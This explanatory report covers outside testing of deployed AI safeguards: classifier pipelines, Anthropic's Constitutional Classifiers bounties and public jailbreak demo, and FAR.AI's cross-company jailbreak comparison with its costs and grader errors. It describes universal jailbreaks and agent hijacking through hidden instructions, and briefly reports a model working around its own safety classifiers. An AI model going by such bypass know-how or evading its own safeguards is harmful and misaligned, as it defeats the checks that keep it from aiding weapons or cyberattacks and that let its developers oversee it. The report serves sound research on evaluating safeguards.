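# Black-box testing of deployed AI safeguards by outside researchers

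## What black-box testing is and what it can check

Black-box testing means examining a system only by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. The term comes from software and security engineering. Testers of AI models usually type requests into a chatbot or send them through an API (the interface that lets other software use the model), then record the responses. They do not see the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) or the company's records.

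Much of this testing concerns safeguards, meaning anything that stops a released model from giving harmful help, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers describe their safeguards in system cards, long documents that accompany a major model, but customers and governments have few ways to check the descriptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how outsiders assess the leading AI companies and found that most evaluators get the same public access as ordinary users, which limits them to black-box testing.

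### One harmful request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with malware. A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller AI system, screens the incoming text and may block it. If the request passes, the main model may refuse it, as its developer trained it to do. If the model starts to answer, a second classifier screens the output and can cut it off partway. Later, the company may search stored conversations for signs of misuse that aren't visible in any single request. If it finds them, it can restrict or suspend the account.

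Real products vary in how they follow this pattern. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as its layers. A 2025 Anthropic report also lists a bug bounty (payment for reported weaknesses), threat intelligence and rapid response among the company's protections. In a newer design, Anthropic replaced the two separate filters with a single classifier that checks each output together with its input, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

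How much of this a tester can see depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, when one of the model's new classifiers triggers in the app, the app passes the request to a Claude Opus model and notifies the user. A program calling the API gets a block by default, with a reason attached. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, describes these responses in more detail. A field in the response gives one of five policy areas, such as cyber or biological harm, or is empty if the refusal fits none of them. The block can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. A refusal that the model writes itself comes back as ordinary text. With this model, a careful tester can therefore tell a classifier block from a trained refusal, and can sometimes see that the model had already begun to comply.

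When a response is blocked before its first word, the tester cannot tell whether the model would have refused anyway. If the tester requests the whole answer at once and lets the API retry on a second model, only the usage record shows whether the first model's answer was blocked before it started or partway through. After such a retry, the API may also send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, so a tester who does not check which model answered can end up testing the wrong one. Where a product returns the same stock apology for everything, the tester cannot tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped the request.

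The difference matters because if a classifier is the only safeguard, anyone who gets past it gets the model's full help, whereas a model trained to refuse would be a second obstacle. A block also doesn't show that the classifier can distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so its cybersecurity classifiers also block many benign requests that resemble harmful ones. A tester who sends only harmful requests may overestimate how well the classifiers make that distinction, so the test should include harmless requests too.

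Monitoring is even harder to observe. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must accept 30 days of data retention. Testers cannot tell from the model's answers what the company does with the stored conversations. They may learn that monitoring exists only when an account stops working, and may not learn which request led to the shutdown.

Fable 5 also briefly had a safeguard that Anthropic designed to be invisible. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card's description of it. On requests about building frontier language models, Fable 5 would not refuse or switch to another model. Instead, Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly. The next day Willison relayed the company's apology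 and its promise to make the safeguard visible, and Anthropic rewrote the card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Without the original passage, an outsider who got poor answers about training infrastructure would have had little basis for telling whether the model was restricted or simply weak in that area.

### Kinds of access

The hidden safeguard became known through a document, and reading a document is a different kind of access from querying a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out this distinction between kinds of access, and much subsequent work uses it.

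| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Run standard test sets, write attacks by hand, try attacks developed on other models |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and the ability to train the model further | Compute attacks directly, look for knowledge inside the network, check whether a little extra training brings back a suppressed ability |
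| Outside-the-box | Training methods, code, data, deployment details and internal test results | Trace a fault to its source, test what the company left untested, judge the company's decisions |

Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, where the tester sees some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

Casper and colleagues argue that audits need more than black-box access. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers choose by judgment and miss failures nobody thought to look for. Black-box testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model it protects. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues conclude that testers with white-box access find more failures, even in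 a system that the public can use only as a black box.

Their own survey of attacks shows that outsiders can still attack models effectively without deeper access. Handwritten attacks are among the most effective against language models. Researchers developed several of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on an openly available model, then tried them on the closed ones. An ordinary account is often enough to show that a particular safeguard fails, but the case for deeper access is strongest when an auditor wants to vouch for a system.

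Black-box access also varies in quality. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a company can let evaluators query a special version of a model, without trained refusals and with the classifiers off. People who test only the commercial product face its guardrails, which can hide what the underlying model can do, and rate limits, which can keep samples too small for sound statistics. A study of safeguards, however, needs the guardrails on because they are what it tests. Charnock and colleagues put black-box access with minimal information at the lowest of three levels. They suggest that it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and match it to "best practice" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

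### Who does the testing

Access depends heavily on the tester's relation to the company. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, distinguish first-party evaluation, which the company does in-house, from second-party evaluation by contractors and third-party evaluation by independent outsiders. (Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, and include auditors who see confidential material by agreement with the company.)

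Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5 itself, but it also engaged external evaluators and let them test different versions of the model, including some without training against harmful behavior. The public doesn't get this access, but evaluators who have it depend on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators can also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

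Independent outsiders lack the privileged access, but they are free from those constraints, and there are far more of them. Longpre and colleagues expect them to bring expertise that no developer has on staff and to respond quickly when a new problem appears.

### What a successful attack proves, and a failed one

Black-box testing can show that a claim about a safeguard is false without anyone looking inside the system. For example, the claim "this system resists attempts to obtain ransomware" is false if one tester obtains working ransomware from the system and a second person repeats the steps with the same result. The testers need to confirm that the named model produced the answer and that the answer works, since a model can sound confident when it is wrong.

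Companies rarely claim that their safeguards are impossible to break. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A single jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, doesn't contradict that claim unless it was easy to find, for example if a beginner found it in an afternoon. To check a claim about difficulty, testers therefore have to report the hours, skill, number of requests and cost involved, as well as whether they succeeded.

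Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If skilled people try for a month and fail, the safeguard is probably not easy to break for people with their skills, methods and budget. This evidence is stronger if they made many varied attempts, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker with a new idea could do. Failed attempts can also cost testers money. Anthropic charges API customers for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in the biology category. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention, but honest testers pay the same charge.

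White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but not rule it out. If researchers could show that nothing in the model's internal activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, they would have much stronger evidence that it treats both alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for showing this are imperfect, and thorough analysis does not yet scale to large models.

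Successes and failures both go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, and Anthropic tells users that Fable 5's classifiers may change. If a company fixes a flaw before anyone else has tested it, a sound finding may be impossible to repeat. So a useful report gives the date, the exact model version and how the tester accessed it. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name.

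### Four kinds of claim, and who wants them checked

The easiest claims to test are that a released product's safeguards block certain requests, or that getting past them takes great effort. These claims are about how the product responds to requests, which anyone with an account can send.

A company that sells access to a model by name also claims that this model is the one answering. The API response usually names the model that answered, but the company fills in that field, so outsiders have to check the claim by comparing the answers with what they know of the model. Substituting another model is technically routine, as Fable 5's fallback shows, although Anthropic discloses that substitution.

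Claims about training practice are harder to check this way. A developer may state that it never rewarded a model for some behavior, or never trained on some kind of data. Training affects a model's outputs, but different training methods can produce the same outputs, so a tester gets hints at best. The direct evidence is in code, data and records, and examining it requires outside-the-box access.

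Outside researchers may have nothing to query when a developer uses a system only internally. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at its release only vetted partners could use it. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's own report that monitoring inside the company had caught rare cases of its successor, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers. These cases were part of a group of incidents that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

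Regulators have a growing interest in all four. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve such documents against practice in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, and much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept its commitments. A black-box test helps a regulator only where a commitment is specific and its effects can be observed in the product.

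Rival developers have a commercial reason to test each other's safeguards. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards is at a competitive disadvantage to one that makes the same claims but spends less, a problem that Brundage and colleagues describe as adverse selection. Rivals are also biased testers, because they benefit from finding failures. This bias matters little when others can reproduce a successful attack, but it is a good reason to ask how a rival chose which results to publish.

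Companies or governments in a safety agreement would each want to know that the others were complying, but none would readily give a competitor access to its weights. They could test each other's public products with only an account, though doing so may violate the terms of service and lead to suspension or a lawsuit. But if the agreement limited how the parties train their most capable models or use them internally, a public product's answers would provide little evidence of whether they complied.

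## Anthropic's 2025 public challenge to break its classifiers

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break an online version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Invited testers had already attacked a prototype for two months without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. A team found one during the public test.

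*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wants to build a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. A single leaked answer gives that person little uplift (added ability beyond what their other tools provide), but a universal jailbreak, which works reliably on nearly every question, in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

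### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a written list of rules for which content the filters should allow and which they should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the two tests, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of harmless topics is meant to keep the filters from blocking ordinary chemistry.

The researchers gave these rules to a language model that had not been trained to refuse, and it wrote example requests and answers for each category. They created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added model-generated attacks and a large pool of harmless requests. Because the training examples come from the rules, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples.

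Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. After each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude writes, the output classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (y = 1), given its first k tokens. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. In training, the researchers penalized wrong estimates at every k, and gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. This matches how the filter works in use, since a low score later on cannot restore an answer that the filter has already cut off.

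### The invited bounty and the public demo

Anthropic ran both tests with HackerOne, a company that organizes bug bounties.

| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demo, February 3–10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
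| Bar for a universal jailbreak | One jailbreak gets answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | One jailbreak strategy gets detailed answers to all eight |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in total | $10,000 for the first to pass all levels and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid in total |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four |
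| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

About 800 people applied for the bounty. Claude 3 Opus scored their written applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours participants spent from usage logs, which they calibrated against hours that some participants reported and may have overstated. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the program it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Participants sent in 113 reports. Nine of these answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

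One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. A software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because the classifier had worked correctly. That decision is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but someone testing a released product would rightly record a failure, since the user received the text.

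The bounty's larger weakness was that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too many for a commercial product. It was also expensive to run because its filters were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Anthropic then built a cheaper version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though it was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

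The bounty participants did not attack the version that uses less compute. Anthropic tested that version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, and the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtained harmful help) fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours therefore doesn't cover this version, which is the one with the 0.38% increase in refusals.

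Anyone could try to break the classifiers in the demo. Anthropic reports 339 participants, but its chart of results shows the same number passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who never passed a level. No one cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. One of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a universal jailbreak. Another used a method that needed substantial changes for some questions, and Anthropic called it borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the other two as using several separate jailbreaks.

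Anthropic had claimed that its filters would make universal jailbreaks take far more effort to find, not that they would stop every one. The demo gives this some support, since hundreds of people tried and one team succeeded. But the 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, and a single attacker with the right idea would need far fewer.

Anthropic also argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. In a real product, the company could investigate users who kept triggering the filters and update the filters when it learned of a weakness. The first argument is sound. The second depends on monitoring and rapid response, which Anthropic left out of the demo, so the result doesn't show how well they work.

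Both tests covered one kind of safeguard and one family of weapons, and used a fixed list of questions and a fixed closing date. Neither covered cyberattacks or agents that browse the web and run programs. Sharma and colleagues list the chatbot setting and the preset questions among their study's limitations.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker, using a model they present only as an illustration. It treats making a weapon as a series of steps and assumes a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, based on their best participant. On that assumption, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is about 0.6%. The model also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because an attacker who gets past the filter on one step can often use the same method on the next.

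### Who sets the questions and grades the answers

Anthropic chose the questions, and this choice strongly affected the result. In the bounty, only four reports got past the filters on the hardest question, while more than 30 did on the easiest. A company could make the same safeguard look stronger or weaker by changing the questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered, but they gave their own participants questions whose answers would be safe to spread, as any responsible organizer would have to.

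For each question, the researchers listed the key points in answers from an unguarded model, and Claude graded participants' answers by counting how many of those points they contained. Some participants learned to score well without getting much useful information. When the researchers read high-scoring answers themselves, they found many that would not have enabled anyone to do the harmful task. The bounty's partial successes therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help got past the classifiers.

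The demo's grader also made errors in the other direction, refusing to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun. Most of the affected users submitted again, so these errors are unlikely to have changed the overall results. Anthropic's judgment about which of the four winners had a *universal* jailbreak matters more, because the main result depends on it and outsiders cannot check it without the transcripts. To its credit, Anthropic published both the grading errors and the successful attack.

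The prizes were modest for the effort involved, at about $20 per hour of testing in the bounty and $15 in the demo, and participants earned almost nothing unless they succeeded. The demo began with no prizes. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported criticism that the company was crowdsourcing its security work to volunteers. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and the first participants cleared every level on the sixth. The money may have attracted better attackers, or participants may just have needed more time. In the bounty, an answer earned the full reward once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so nobody had a financial reason to look for a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced one.

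### The successor system

Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that month, it moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further testing of the two-filter design. Participants sent 695,000 queries to one version of it and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail bar. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Some of these attacks made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. Getting past a filter therefore doesn't always give an attacker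 the model's full ability, but the loss varies widely, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

The replacement, Constitutional Classifiers++, checks outputs together with their inputs. First, a probe, a very simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, checks all traffic using almost no extra compute. It then sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block them. Anthropic says the system increases compute by about 1%.

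In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But most of that drop came before the redesign, since the two-filter version that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused 0.073%.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. This is a good result, but the numbers are small. The same number of attempts would have found about four such vulnerabilities at the rate for the two-filter design, and about two at the rate for an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. The final system's result is therefore not clearly different from the intermediate version's. The rates are also harder to compare because Anthropic had replaced half the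 questions between the campaigns, raised the top prize to $35,000, and given testers sample questions with the grading lists.

The intermediate version also provides the best evidence on whether bounties attract the most skilled attackers. Bounty participants sent it 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer every question. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result alone would therefore have made the system seem harder to break than it was. The final system has a better record, but its main test was another, smaller bounty.

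### Company bounties in 2026

No standing public bounty from a large developer has replaced the 2025 demo. Anthropic runs a public program for flaws in its code and infrastructure, but the program's May 2026 terms exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. It has a separate HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI (2026) also excluded jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, and directed researchers to occasional private campaigns instead.

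One of these campaigns, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, opened in April. Vetted testers competed for $25,000 by looking for a single prompt that would get answers to five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. This target is narrower than Anthropic's, since an attack that needs several turns would apparently not qualify. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the campaign an ongoing private program and doubled the reward.

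The private programs pay more than the 2025 demo did, but the public learns less from them. OpenAI's April terms place all prompts, answers and findings under a nondisclosure agreement, so participants can't say that they broke the safeguard or that they think the questions were badly chosen. Anthropic's public program is less strict. The company supports researchers' right to publish but controls the timing, because it asks them to disclose nothing, including the existence of a flaw, until they have its written confirmation.

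A contest run by a third party avoids some of these problems. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its public platform for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses). According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Participants try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Because there are several sponsors, no one company controls the whole contest, but all four are paying for tests of the kind of product they sell. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, with vetted participants under nondisclosure agreements.

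Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do this work has shrunk. The top performer on the original platform, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up. Fredrikson's company sells such testing and benefits if people think testers are scarce. If he is right, though, a public contest that nobody wins is weaker evidence that a safeguard is strong than it was in 2024.

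## FAR.AI's 2026 comparison of four companies' safeguards

Anthropic's contests tested its own safeguards with questions it chose, so they could not show how those safeguards compare with another company's. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, used ordinary API access to try the same attacks on leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of these attacks were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

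### The requests and the attacks

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests in each domain ask for technical details that have little or no legitimate use, without stating a purpose. The other half are less technical but make the harmful intent obvious.

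The researchers jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and used it to write most of the requests. Outside experts reviewed the technical half, with two rating each request. They mostly agreed that the requests were realistic and harmful, but less so in chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has industrial or educational uses. FAR.AI also asked the four target models to label the requests. Three labeled all 360 as harmful, and Grok 4.5 labeled 359 as harmful. This check adds little, because the researchers counted a request as labeled "harmful" if the model refused to label it or the attempt was blocked.

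FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of which it adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It rewrote them because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate in public. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, and the others strengthen the attack, change the form of the text or follow up on the first answer. FAR.AI tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any model.

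### Three stages of testing

Sending every request with every attack to four models would have taken about 2.2 million requests. FAR.AI instead dropped weak attacks early:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The researchers scored each attack separately for each model and domain. An attack that passed the first stage only for chemistry on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, went on to the second stage only for that combination. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it passed the third stage in at least one domain. Anthropic's 2024 bounty instead required answers to all ten of its questions, so the two studies' counts of universal jailbreaks are not comparable.

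Three automated graders, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer. The first judged how fully it complied, the second whether it addressed the actual request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer needed at least 0.75 out of 1 from each of the first two and at least 0.5 from the third. The lists of expected content came from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, a method adapted from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers.

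### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Requests answered without a jailbreak, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exists | 1 |

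These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the share of random attacks that succeed is about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both intervals are well above the rates consistent with zero successes in 1,000.

The red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks far more often than the random ones, 77% of the time for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both sets of attacks mostly exploited the same weaknesses. The ten combinations of these two models and the five domains ranked in nearly the same order by success rate for both sets (a rank correlation of 0.93).

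FAR.AI had tested some older models two weeks earlier and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. For Grok 4.3, the red-teamer's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology, but none of them was universal on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

For the last column of the table, FAR.AI sent every request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if at least one response passed all three graders. The four models look almost equally safe on this test, so a tester who sent only direct requests would have missed most of the difference between them. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported the same pattern in this Chinese model, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass.

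FAR.AI also recorded how often each API rejected a direct request before the model generated anything. Fable 5's API rejected every direct request this way, so these requests tested only the filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's API rejected at least 97% of the biology requests and almost none in the other domains. Grok 4.5's API rejected more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and fewer than 10% elsewhere.

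Biology is also the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This overlap suggests that separate filters helped but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in chemistry and explosives, although its API rarely blocked direct requests in those domains. The graders also made the most mistakes in biology.

### What zero out of 1,000 shows

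Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks FAR.AI's program could assemble are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. If *p* is 0.3%, that chance is

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A larger *p* would make the result even less likely, so with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of such attacks work. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The Wilson interval, which FAR.AI uses in its charts, gives a limit of about 0.4%.

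The program can assemble more than 100 million attacks, so a success rate at the 0.3% limit would mean more than 300,000 successful ones. An attacker needs only one, but at that rate would have to try more than 300 attacks on average to find it.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same 67 techniques. It doesn't apply to the 500 expert attacks, because one person chose them rather than sampling them at random. Their failure on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is still good evidence, since many of the same attacks worked on the other two models.

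### Errors by the graders

The counts also depend on whether the automated graders recognized successful attacks. To check, five members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 answers and judged for themselves which attacks had succeeded. They disagreed with the graders on 84 answers. Reviewers then reread those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the graders on 18. In the final figures, the graders missed 23.6% of true successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes.

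If those rates apply evenly, an attack that really works on 90% of requests gets a score of

0.90 × (1 − 0.236) + 0.10 × 0.023 ≈ 0.69.

The first term is the successes the graders recognize, and the second is the failures they wrongly count as successes. The total of 69% is below the 75% pass mark, so FAR.AI would not count this attack as a universal jailbreak. By the same arithmetic, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low.

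Misses also affect the first stage. At the graders' measured error rates, an attack that works on 75% of requests would have about a 20% chance of failing the eight-request screen, compared with about 3% if the graders were perfect.

In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 true successes. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak. The lack of universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it seems. But the misses can't be spread evenly, because ten expert attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass 75% in biology. The graders probably judge some kinds of answer more accurately than others.

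The miss rate is also uncertain for the two strongest companies. Of the 600 answers, 400 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced between answers the graders had passed and answers they had failed. The other 200 came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The sample did not include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All the true successes were among the 400. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models because the error rates are similar across models, but the miss rates they compare come only from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that were easy to break.

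People found no true successes in the 200 answers from the Claude and GPT models, 100 per model. On first reading, they marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes that the graders had missed, but they reclassified all five as failures on the second reading. The rule of three therefore puts each model's overall success rate at 3% or less. A sample of this size could still miss a handful of universal jailbreaks among 1,500 attacks, but it would almost certainly not miss hundreds of them, the number found for Grok 4.5.

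### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated its main cost figures by dividing what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. The post also wrongly describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, because the study found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

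An average over 63 jailbreaks doesn't describe a real attacker, who may need only one. Many of the 63 may also be variations on the same idea. An appendix to the study therefore models an attacker who takes attacks one at a time in random order. This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests and stops at the first one that passes the 75% mark. Roughly,

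cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried before one works.

The number of attacks tried is higher when the successful ones closely resemble each other, because near-duplicates do not count as separate chances to succeed.

This method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. If the attacker skips the short screen and tests every attack in full, the costs rise to $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weakest domain for Grok 4.5 depends on the method, because cyber is the cheapest by the simple average but the most expensive of the four in the appendix. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

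FAR.AI found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate an average cost per success. Instead, it used the rule of three to put an upper limit on the success rate, which gave a minimum average cost of about $14,200. A lucky attacker could still find a jailbreak sooner. FAR.AI gives the same figure wherever it found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Because the figure depends on how much FAR.AI searched, it cannot show which of these safeguards is strongest.

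All these figures cover only the price of API requests. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out labor and the cost of replacing suspended accounts. Suspensions could matter a lot, because the first stage alone took 60,000 harmful requests per model, and a company that monitors its traffic would have a good chance of noticing them. However, a skilled attacker wouldn't search at random. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the red-teamer's attacks was about 26 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak as a random attack.

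### Fixed attacks and unchecked answers

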